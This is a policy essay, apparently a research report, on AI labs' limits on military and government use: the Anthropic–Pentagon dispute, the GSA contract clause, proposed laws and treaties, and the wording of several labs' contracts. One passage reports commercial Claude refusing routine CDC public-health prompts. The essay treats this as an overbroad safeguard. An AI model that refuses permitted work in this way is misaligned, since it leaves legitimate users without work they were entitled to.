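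How much the objection from democratic authority should trouble a supporter of red lines depends on which uses the labs prohibit. If the labs jointly refused to let the Pentagon plan logistics, they would be taking over a public decision, and Congress would be right to stop them. If they jointly refused to run surveillance of the whole population, the government would still have every power it had before the models existed. It could pass a law, build its own system or try to compel supply, and each of these would make an official publicly responsible for the decision. The objection is therefore best read as a reason to keep the joint list very short and to include a promise that the labs will defer to legislation that expressly addresses a prohibited use.

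The argument also applies to fewer customers than its advocates tend to suggest. Voters' consent gives the US Army a claim on an American supplier, but it gives no such claim to a private company or to a monarchy's security service, whose orders may be lawful in its own country. Someone can fully accept AFPI's view and still want labs to jointly refuse those customers.

### The clause for civilian agencies

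The principle spread briefly from the Pentagon to the rest of the government. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that federal agencies buy from. On March 6, 2026, a week after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, it released a draft contract clause for AI systems, number 552.239-7001. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require a contractor to grant the government an irrevocable license to use its system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting vendor policies or commercial terms.

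GSA's draft would have affected even labs that had no contract with the government. Many agencies get their AI through a reseller or a consulting firm, and the draft would have made that contractor responsible for the conduct of the company that owned or ran the model. The reseller would still have had to follow the lab's usage policy, so it could have promised the government something the lab prohibited.

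Two details of the clause would have let labs keep some red lines. GSA specified that the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. A refusal trained into the model would presumably have been allowed, while a separate filter that blocked the same request would have had to be removed, so the clause gave labs an odd incentive to move their limits from the contract and the filter into the weights. An agency and its contractor could also revise the license by mutual consent for a single order, so an agency that was content with a lab's red lines could have kept them.

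Industry disliked the draft's unlimited license and ban on foreign components, among other things. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause from Refresh 31 to Refresh 32, two of the periodic updates to its main catalog of contracts. On June 17 GSA (2026) published a revised text in the Federal Register that dropped both the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The license is now "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order (Venable, 2026, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*). GSA also withdrew the freedom to renegotiate terms order by order and required the contracting officer's written authorization for any adjustment.

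At the end of September, GSA issued the proposed clause as a class deviation, a standing departure from the agency's own purchasing rules. Officials could use it immediately, and it took effect on October 19. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add the clause to the catalog contracts on November 6, through what was by then Refresh 34.

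The final clause still overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. That matters even with a license like the June one, because what an agency may do then depends on the scope of work. A contract to summarize benefit applications gives an agency no right to build profiles of the applicants. But if the agency writes profiling into the order and the contractor signs, the order may well override the lab's usage policy. A lab that sells through resellers would have to check the contracts they sign.

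GSA's retreat is modest evidence against the Department's position. Officials of the same administration asked vendors in March to permit all lawful uses, and by June had proposed dropping that requirement, apparently because vendors objected. The comparison is limited because a civilian agency loses less than an army when a supplier refuses. But the episode is relevant to labs considering joint action, because companies publicly told a shared customer, through a process the customer had set up, that its terms were too broad, and the terms changed.

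The government also used the clause to limit what models may say. The June draft told contractors to keep "partisan or ideological judgments" out of their models' outputs. GSA removed most of that language from the final version but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that it could become code for refusing to work with a company over its content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version struck a better balance but saw "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor. Letting governments set the limits is therefore likely to bring some that supporters of the approach did not ask for.

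### Putting the red lines into law

Tegmark, who teaches at MIT and leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, accepts the government's premise that companies should not decide but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. When the dispute broke out, he told TechCrunch that the labs had helped create their own predicament. They had spent years resisting binding regulation and asking the public to trust them, so no law supported their promises when the Pentagon challenged them. The criticism is harsh on Anthropic, which had supported some regulation, but it identifies why Amodei could tell Hegseth in February only that a use was wrong or unsafe, and not that the law forbade it.

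Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026 to supply the missing law. The bill would bar the Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions are close to Anthropic's red lines, and the third goes beyond them.

If Congress enacted provisions like these, it would most likely do so in the defense authorization act, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. So far, the act's provisions on autonomous weapons have mostly been reporting requirements. The fiscal 2025 act, for example, ordered yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons. Congress learns from these reports what the Department has done, but the requirement to report doesn't prohibit anything. But the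 act is hard for a president to block. When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode the veto within days.

A statute of this kind would bind the buyer, which no pledge can do, so it would apply regardless of which lab was willing to sell or whether the Department built the model itself. No lab would lose a contract by refusing, because no competitor could lawfully take it. The statute would also work through the clause that Anthropic refused to sign. A contract for "any lawful use" permits whatever the law permits, so if Congress outlawed a use, every such contract in the government would immediately stop permitting it, with no renegotiation. An official who agrees with Hegseth and Michael that the law should be the only limit would have no principled ground for complaint.

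Enforcement would also be firmer, though by less than it might seem. Congress can cut off money for a forbidden program, inspectors general can investigate it, and an officer who breaks a statute risks more than losing access to the software. Courts are less reliable, because people who suspect secret surveillance often cannot prove that they were surveilled, and judges dismiss their cases for that reason. A law that uses the term "mass surveillance" without defining it would also leave the Department's lawyers to decide doubtful cases, as "any lawful use" did.

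Slotkin's bill also covers only the Pentagon, so it would not stop a lab from helping a foreign ministry watch its citizens, or a data broker from doing the analysis privately. To match a uniform red line, Congress would have to regulate sellers as well. The European Union has done this for a few uses. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces by any provider, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. But governments that regulate AI tend to exempt the customers who started this dispute, and the act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

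A bill that the administration opposes can sit in committee for years, while models change every few months and Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. This delay is the best argument for a joint commitment, even for people who think companies should not decide, because labs could adopt one in a week as a stopgap. Tegmark's complaint suggests a condition, that the labs also lobby for a statute to replace the commitment. A company that holds a red line while opposing a law that sets the same limit is keeping the decision for itself.

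### Treaties

No American statute binds the Chinese or Russian army, and officials who fear losing a race will cite that against any limit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, was an attempt to address this problem internationally. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement. Their examples of possible red lines include mass surveillance and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. They wanted international rules to build on companies' voluntary commitments and hold every advanced developer to them.

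States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Their December 2025 draft, as quoted by Opinio Juris, describes systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A lab could adopt that description now, and labs that used it in a joint commitment would at least avoid arguing over whose definition to use. However, the talks run by consensus, so any state with an advanced program can hold them up.

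Governments have found a way around that problem before. Those that wanted to ban antipersonnel landmines gave up on the same convention in 1996, negotiated among themselves, and had a treaty ready for signature in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. All three joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it took more than a decade to negotiate and entered into force only in 1997. Governments could probably agree on a ban on autonomous weapons quickly or get the main military powers to join one, but doing both seems unlikely.

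Treaties are less suited to limiting domestic surveillance than to limiting weapons. States give up weapons partly because their rivals do too, which makes each side somewhat safer. A government gains very little safety when a foreign government stops watching its own people, so it has little reason to bargain for that or to punish a breach. Limits on domestic surveillance therefore depend on each country's own law, and where the rulers want the surveillance, the supplier's refusal may be the only limit left.

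## The case for different terms for different customers

A lab can refuse a use to some customers and allow it for others. An intelligence agency may lawfully read a foreign general's email, but a private detective may not. A question about how a virus escapes vaccines is routine from a public health laboratory and worrying from a stranger. Customers differ in what the law lets them do, how well they understand the work and who supervises them. If a lab ignores those differences, its rules will be too strict for some customers and too loose for others.

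Under Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a page on its help site, the company may write special terms for a government agency after considering whether its models suit the work, what legal authority the agency has, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, whether the agency is willing to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much "independent and democratic oversight" the agency is under. The oversight criterion is essential because legal authority alone would qualify the secret police of most dictatorships. OpenAI takes a similar position in its principles for national security partnerships. It concedes that some important US allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", but says that strategic alignment alone should not decide whether to work with them.

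Private customers can get different terms too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets the general rules for Claude, lets security researchers and life scientists apply to verification programs for access to a model with adjusted safeguards.

### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025, commercial Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a small example of the problems caused by giving every customer the same terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California did not describe the refused prompts in its August 2026 order. But a disease agency has to ask how pathogens spread and resist treatment, and such questions can look like preparation for making a biological agent more transmissible or harder to treat, which Anthropic's general policy forbids.

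Anthropic took a while to fix the problem for the CDC. In an email sent during its contract negotiations with the Department of War, so in December 2025 or later, the company wrote that the issue was "now almost resolved". The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the solution. But the government's lawyers repeatedly cited the episode as one reason the Department had lost trust in Anthropic.

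The episode is a better argument against uniform safeguards than against uniform rules. A safeguard caused the refusals, and the CDC may not have broken any rule. Anthropic tells users that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. The company could have given the agency a differently adjusted model while holding it to the same usage policy as everyone else.

Offensive cyber operations are a clearer case for changing the rule itself. Anthropic's general policy forbids breaking into a computer system without the owner's authorization, and a hostile army won't authorize an attack on its own systems. Adjusting the model's safeguards wouldn't make such an operation comply, so a lab that wants to support this work needs separate terms.

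### Anthropic's terms for the Department of War

By January 2026 the Department had such terms. The US District Court recorded that they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work but kept the two red lines.

This was far looser than what an ordinary customer gets. Under the current general policy, a company may not track even one person's movements or communications without consent. It may not write targeting software or put a weapon on a drone, whether or not a human decides when to fire. The two red lines add almost nothing to these restrictions, so they matter mainly to a customer that Anthropic has excused from the rest of the policy. That may help explain why Pentagon officials thought the red lines were aimed at them, even though they apply to everyone.

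An outsider would not learn from Anthropic's help page how far the Department's terms went. The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example of an exception and lists "malicious cyber operations" among the restrictions that remain. Anthropic may not regard a lawful military operation as malicious, but few readers would guess that from the wording.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a related complaint about how Anthropic trains its models. In January 2026 the company published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values and behavior it wants Claude to have. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that the document is written for "mainline, general-access" models. Anthropic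 told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the Claude that soldiers use, and that where contracts are at stake there may be "no published rules at all".

Abiri's conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. "Wouldn't necessarily" leaves open that much of the constitution applies, and the court noted that Claude Gov has some of the same protections as commercial Claude. But Anthropic hasn't said publicly which parts apply, though it probably could without revealing anything secret. Citizens would most want a military model to include the passage about soldiers.

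Abiri proposes that public institutions decide what values models should have. A lab could address part of the complaint sooner by promising that no version of its model, including classified ones, will be trained to carry out the few uses its red lines prohibit.

### A uniform policy or a uniform minimum

Shared red lines would set a uniform minimum, meaning a few prohibitions that apply to every customer and that no customer can negotiate away. A lab could still vary most of its rules. The CDC's refusals and the example of cyber operations are good reasons not to want a uniform policy, in which every rule is the same for every customer, but none of the main parties to the dispute was asking for one. The case for different terms gives little reason to oppose a uniform minimum.

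This argument offers a way to choose which limits belong in the shared minimum. If some customer has the authority, expertise and oversight to make a use acceptable, the rules on that use should vary by customer. Rules on breaking into computers can vary, for example, because an intelligence agency under legislative supervision can have good reasons to do it. A ban on making biological weapons belongs in the minimum, because an international convention forbids nearly every government from making them.

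A ban on mass domestic surveillance also belongs in the minimum. The more legal authority a customer has over the people it watches, the more harm it can do with what it learns, and expertise only makes it better at watching. Oversight could help, but the surveillance threatens the legislators, judges and journalists who would have to provide it. OpenAI gives much the same reason in its principles, warning that such surveillance can undermine the institutions that democratic accountability depends on.

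Fully autonomous weapons are a harder case, because a lab might reasonably make an exception for a careful and well-supervised army. A lab that wants to prohibit this use for every customer has to argue either that no army can yet make such weapons reliable, or that a person should make the decision to kill however reliable the weapons become.

Anthropic's published rules do not separate the restrictions that apply to every customer from those that can vary. The company describes the "Universal Usage Standards" in its general policy as applying "to all users and use cases". But in the same policy it reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain governments, and that clause exempts no prohibition. The two red lines rest on Anthropic's contracts and Amodei's public statements.

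### How other labs changed their terms

In 2018, Google set minimum limits that applied to every customer. Its AI principles listed applications it would not design or deploy, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

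The Intercept (2024) reported that, until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The second phrase covers a whole profession, including work that endangers nobody. OpenAI removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson told Verdict that the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old wording allowed this.

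That is a reasonable complaint about an overbroad rule, but OpenAI was less open about the change. The changelog entry for that day in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes an update to make the policies "clearer" and to give "more service-specific guidance", without mentioning the military.

Meta kept its general ban on military use but made an exception for US national security work. The policy for Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download, prohibits uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the prohibition. In November 2024, Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that Oracle was using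 Llama to help technicians repair aircraft and that Scale AI was adapting it for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

Clegg wrote that governments should use AI ethically and in line with international law, but named no use that Meta would refuse them. Under Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an agency whose plans the Llama policy prohibits can send Meta a detailed request. So Meta sets different terms for different customers and, at least in these documents, no minimum limits that apply to all of them. Since anyone can download the model, the main practical difference between the US Army and a foreign army is that the US Army has Meta's permission.

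Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue on February 4, 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new principles, the company cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and its belief that democracies should lead. It now assesses each piece of work by whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", and the post does not mention weapons or surveillance. The 2018 principles had applied almost the same test to other harmful technologies, but put those two on the list so that nobody would weigh their benefits against their risks.

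Google's classified agreement of April 2026 permits "any lawful government purpose". It also requires the company to help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI's contract also permits all lawful uses, but the company says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

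OpenAI has since moved toward a uniform minimum, and its published version is now the clearest of the four labs'. Under the usage policies that took effect on November 20, 2026, customers need OpenAI's review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, and it may grant a particular partner exceptions to some of its rules. But "all customers and uses" must comply with its requirements on human judgment in high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and with its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal oversight. OpenAI also says in its principles that it will not support uses that conflict with them, "regardless of the partner".

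It is unclear how this fits with the company's existing contract. The agreement that OpenAI published in February allows the Department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. If the Department relaxed its policy, the contract would seem to permit uses that the principles might not, and the new usage policies do not specify which would prevail. OpenAI can also revise its minimum quickly. It announced the November rules on October 21, a month before they took effect.

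### Where AI firms would stop

Most AI firms have not avoided military work on principle. Andrew Bowne, a lawyer in the US armed forces, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms for his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). He concluded that the firms saw the Department as an attractive customer, despite its slow and rigid contracting. They preferred contracts they could negotiate and adjust during the work over contracts with fixed requirements. Bowne also recommended that the Department develop an ethical framework for AI with industry, academia and international partners.

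Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause goes against both findings, since it is a fixed requirement that the Department wrote alone. Most of the large companies accepted it anyway, which suggests that they cared more about having the Department as a customer than about getting the kind of contract they prefer.

The labs' own recent statements and conduct are more specific about where a firm would stop. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic will help defend the country in any way that would not make it "more like our autocratic adversaries". OpenAI does not rule out helping to choose targets. Its principles call for "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of that work, and rule out systems that leave people without appropriate judgment over the use of force.

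In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. So a company that weighs each case can still refuse a project. But nobody outside Google could have predicted the decision from its principles, and the decision does not commit Google to refusing similar projects.

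### Whether exceptions spread

Tailored terms may be hard to limit. Once a lab makes an exception for a good customer, the customer asks for another, and the lab has to explain why its remaining rules matter more than the one it gave up.

Anthropic's terms for government customers loosened between 2024 and 2026. Its first government exceptions, announced in 2024, covered only legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as detecting covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. Its restrictions on weapons and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. By January 2026 the Department could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, and during the negotiations Anthropic offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

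A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic and the Department had learned more about each other. The Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and Anthropic had received only praise for Claude's performance. A lab that tailors its terms sensibly will loosen them as trust grows, so the loosening alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

It is more telling that the loosening stopped at the same two prohibitions, even when keeping them put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. A minimum set of limits probably helps a lab hold out, because its negotiators know in advance which requests to refuse. But Google's experience suggests that this is not reliable. Its 2018 list was public and applied to everyone, and the company still withdrew it when its view of the competition changed.

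Emil Michael said that at the meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's minimum had exceptions too, but that the Department would have had to call the company in real time to request them. The court's order contains no other account of that discussion. Michael gave his account three weeks after the memorandum in which he accused Anthropic of claiming an approval role in operations, to explain what he had meant. He had a strong interest in making the company look like a threat, and the court found nothing else in the record to support the accusation, but he does at least describe a specific, dated conversation.

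If Michael is right, Anthropic may have meant the telephone call as a concession, a way to help in an unforeseen emergency. It would have been a poor concession, because a commander could not plan around permission that might not come, and Anthropic would have had to judge an operation while it was under way. Amodei said in February that the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner", but granting exceptions by telephone would have required it to do that. Scientific American reported that a senior administration official had also told Axios it was "unworkable" for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic.

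Exceptions granted in classified work would also be invisible to everyone else, so outsiders would find it hard to tell a red line that a lab can secretly lift from no red line at all. OpenAI's approach has a milder version of the same weakness. The company intends its decisions on individual cases to build up "case law" that makes the principles clearer over time. Unlike courts, which publish their judgments, OpenAI has promised only to share its precedents within the company and to announce any resulting changes to the principles.

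Labs that wanted a joint minimum could rule out exceptions for individual customers. If a prohibition turned out to be wrong, they would amend it publicly and in writing, and the new wording would apply to every customer from the same date.

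## Do the labs' red lines forbid the same things?

Labs can share a minimum only if they mean the same thing by it. In April 2026, Axios reported that Google and OpenAI both claimed the same red lines, against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two subjects over which Anthropic had lost its Pentagon work. But labs announce red lines in a few words, while customers have to obey their contracts, and the contracts differ on the use that Amodei described in most detail: an agency lawfully buying Americans' location records and having a model turn them into profiles.

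### The wording, lab by lab

Outsiders know some of these contracts much better than others. Amodei's statement of February 26 explains Anthropic's two limits with reasons and examples, while the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the usage policy in a phrase. OpenAI published several clauses of its February contract and an addition dated March 2. Google's agreement for classified work is secret, but The Information, a technology news site, reported one sentence of it, which ClearanceJobs reprinted. For xAI, the evidence is Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), in which a defense official confirmed that the company had signed a deal for classified systems. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

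The Department described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" when it announced its deals with eight suppliers for classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes, but does not establish, that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI. One supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026).

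*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) added more details in September. The Intercept had sued for the contracts with the help of a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Most concern the July 2025 contracts for prototypes. The papers on OpenAI's classified deal include a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that their deals lack one, because The Intercept was still waiting for their equivalents of OpenAI's classified contract.

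The table compares the terms for the Department of War, and its last column covers everyone else.

| Lab | Prohibited use | Who is protected | Separate ban or existing law? | If the law changes | Who interprets it | Resellers and private customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Mass domestic surveillance; fully autonomous weapons | Americans (surveillance); everyone (weapons) | Separate ban | The ban stays | Anthropic, by Michael's account | Platform partners accepted the Department's terms; the general policy is stricter |
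| **OpenAI** | Domestic surveillance, including with purchased data; directing weapons, or making other high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human | U.S. persons and nationals (surveillance) | Surveillance: partly separate. Weapons and decisions: existing rules | Disputed | No one named in the published clauses | The contract covers only the Department; the general usage policy separately bans mass domestic surveillance for all customers |
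| **Google** | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | No group named | Separate wording, but weak | The wording stays, but "any lawful government purpose" may cover more | Google reportedly has no veto | Not covered by the reported sentence |
| **xAI** | None reported beyond the law | Whomever the law protects | Existing law | The limit moves with it | In practice, the Department | None reported |
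| **Other classified suppliers** | None published beyond the law | Whomever the law protects | Existing law, as far as is known | The limit moves with it | In practice, the Department | None reported |

Disagreement over who would interpret the terms did much to sour the talks between Anthropic and the Department. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic wanted to judge any case outside its terms itself, and that he had protested, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department". Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the Department's lawyers make that judgment instead. Neither side proposed sending doubtful cases to a neutral party.

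The clause the Department wanted from Anthropic would also have extended "all lawful uses" to the Department's contractors and subcontractors, according to the US District Court. Private companies would then have had the same looser terms as the Department when they worked for it.

### Location data that an agency bought

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records from a data broker and uses a model to work out where each of two million Americans sleeps, works and worships, and whom they meet. The office has no warrant and suspects nobody in particular.

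US law probably allows this. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before a search, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court applied that rule to phone companies' records of their customers' locations. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security law expert, treats such data as the main enforceable exception to the government's general freedom to analyze whatever it buys.

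The exception is narrow. *Carpenter* concerned records that investigators had compelled a phone company to hand over, but brokers also sell location data from phone apps to anyone who pays. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy such data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that an agency buying data in bulk and analyzing it with AI "may end up, in effect, engaging in mass surveillance of Americans", and that no law forbids this.

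AI also removes the practical limit, which was the labor of reading so much data. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a system that searches a large database of messages and assigns each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

Officials also give some key terms special meanings. According to the same post, the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" to mean only searching its databases in bulk, which it says it doesn't do, and calls building those databases "gathering". If a ban on mass domestic surveillance doesn't define the term, the Department could therefore read it as forbidding less than the public would.

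**Anthropic's line forbids the profiles.** Amodei gave almost the same example, citing the records of Americans' "movements, web browsing, and associations" that the government can buy without a warrant. But the word "mass" is vague. Two million people clearly count, but the office might ask for profiles of the 400 people whose phones were near a protest, and Amodei's statement doesn't establish whether 400 is enough. Anthropic's general policy would rule out those profiles too, since it forbids tracking even one person without consent, but the Department had looser terms.

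**OpenAI's February contract probably allowed them.** OpenAI had announced a red line against mass domestic surveillance in nearly the same words as Anthropic's. The contract clause behind it barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws and directives listed in the contract. An office with a written procedure could argue that its monitoring was constrained, and that the data was not private because the Pentagon's manual on intelligence activities counts information that anyone can buy as publicly available. If the listed laws allow the purchase, the words "as consistent with these authorities" seem to allow it too. The contract also required a foreign intelligence purpose for handling private information in intelligence work, which would stop some programs of this kind, but not one that an office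 ran as base security.

**OpenAI's March addition, on its most natural reading, forbids them.** It bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence records the Department's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which describes the broker's records. The addition omits the word "mass", so on its face it protects the 400 people near the protest, and would protect even one person. The protected group is also fairly clear, because in intelligence law "U.S. persons" includes citizens and permanent residents, but not a foreign student on a visa.

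Two parts of this wording are still open to argument. The first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. That reading is possible but strained, because it would leave the second sentence with almost no effect on purchased data. The word "intentionally" is a more serious problem. An office could buy the records to look for foreign agents near a naval base and say that the two million Americans were in the data by accident. Anthropic had warned in the negotiations that a model might similarly end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", as the US District Court noted, and a ban on intentional surveillance does not cover that.

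**Google's sentence leaves the question open.** The parties agree that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used for" them. The sentence ends with the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" often only gives advice. The qualifier may also apply to both uses or to weapons alone. If it applies to both, the office can build the profiles as long as somebody supervises the model. That is an odd way to limit surveillance, since abusive surveillance can be supervised too. Axios reported that Turner called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that Google reportedly has no power to veto a use.

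**The office can go ahead under xAI's reported terms** because the purchase is lawful. It can also go ahead with the other suppliers for classified networks, unless they have unpublished terms that forbid it. Microsoft told a court that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance, but the published description of its deal has no such limit.

### A weapon that a person switches on but does not aim

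Suppose an officer chooses when to send an armed drone over a particular stretch of road, but a model chooses which vehicles to attack and carries out the attacks.

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, this is an autonomous weapon because, once someone activates it, it can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment. Astral Codex Ten points out that the government has called that word a "flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the kind of war. The officer could claim to have exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the road.

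Anthropic's line probably forbids the drone. Amodei objected to weapons that automate both selecting and engaging targets, as this drone does. But he also described them as taking humans out of the loop "entirely", and the Department could argue that a person switched the drone on. The stricter reading is more likely because Amodei thought current models were too unreliable to choose targets, and a person who only starts the drone cannot correct its choices.

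Missile defense shows why the definition needs more work. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025 Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to the article. Anthropic says that every draft of its terms allowed missile defense. Yet an interceptor may also choose its targets after a person has switched it on, because people are too slow to do so. If Anthropic permits the interceptor and forbids the drone, the difference must be that the interceptor targets missiles and the drone targets people. The court's phrase for the Department's policy, "lethal autonomous warfare", suggests this distinction, but Amodei's public definition does not include it.

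OpenAI's contract rules the drone out only if a law, regulation or "Department policy" already requires human control. No statute requires it for this drone, and the directive's standard of appropriate judgment is weaker, so the clause may never apply. OpenAI relied instead on running its models only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in a data center can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon had also discussed a cloud-based workaround in their last talks, without success.

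Google's is the only published text that mentions "target selection", so its subject matches the drone most closely, but its qualifier about appropriate oversight removes most of the restriction. xAI's standard permits the drone if the Department follows the law of war and its own directive.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, doubts that any of these limits mean much. She told The Intercept that labs kept announcing firm red lines long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. All four contracts from July 2025, including Anthropic's, refer to refining models for such systems. But the Pentagon also uses that term for unarmed vehicles, and Amodei openly supported partly autonomous weapons. The contracts show close cooperation on military autonomy, but they do not show that a lab agreed to build the drone in this example.

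### Are OpenAI's terms equal to Anthropic's?

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. It thought its red lines were more enforceable because it would keep control of its safety systems and have cleared staff involved. It also wrote that the Department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal, that the contract made this explicit, and that the contract referred to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that a later change would not loosen the limits.

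The Decoder reported that Amodei, in a leaked memo, accused Altman of publicly supporting Anthropic's red lines while signing a contract that effectively undermined them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that the legal language OpenAI had shared offered "almost no protections".

The critics have the stronger argument about what happens if the law changes. The contract dates only one of the rules it relies on, Directive 3000.09, and it cites the dated version for the requirement to test autonomous systems before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the secretary rewrote the directive, the old testing rules might still apply under the contract, but "Department policy" would most naturally mean the new policy. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships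 said the company meant the law as it stood at signing, but the expert Astral Codex Ten consulted considered that a highly unusual reading of such language. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding one sentence that fixed the date for every rule in the contract.

Another, weaker criticism in the post is that the opening permission, for "all lawful purposes", would not automatically give way to the limits after it. But courts usually read a specific limit as an exception to a general permission, because otherwise the limit would have no purpose. The main problem with the February limits was that they prohibited little that existing law did not already prohibit.

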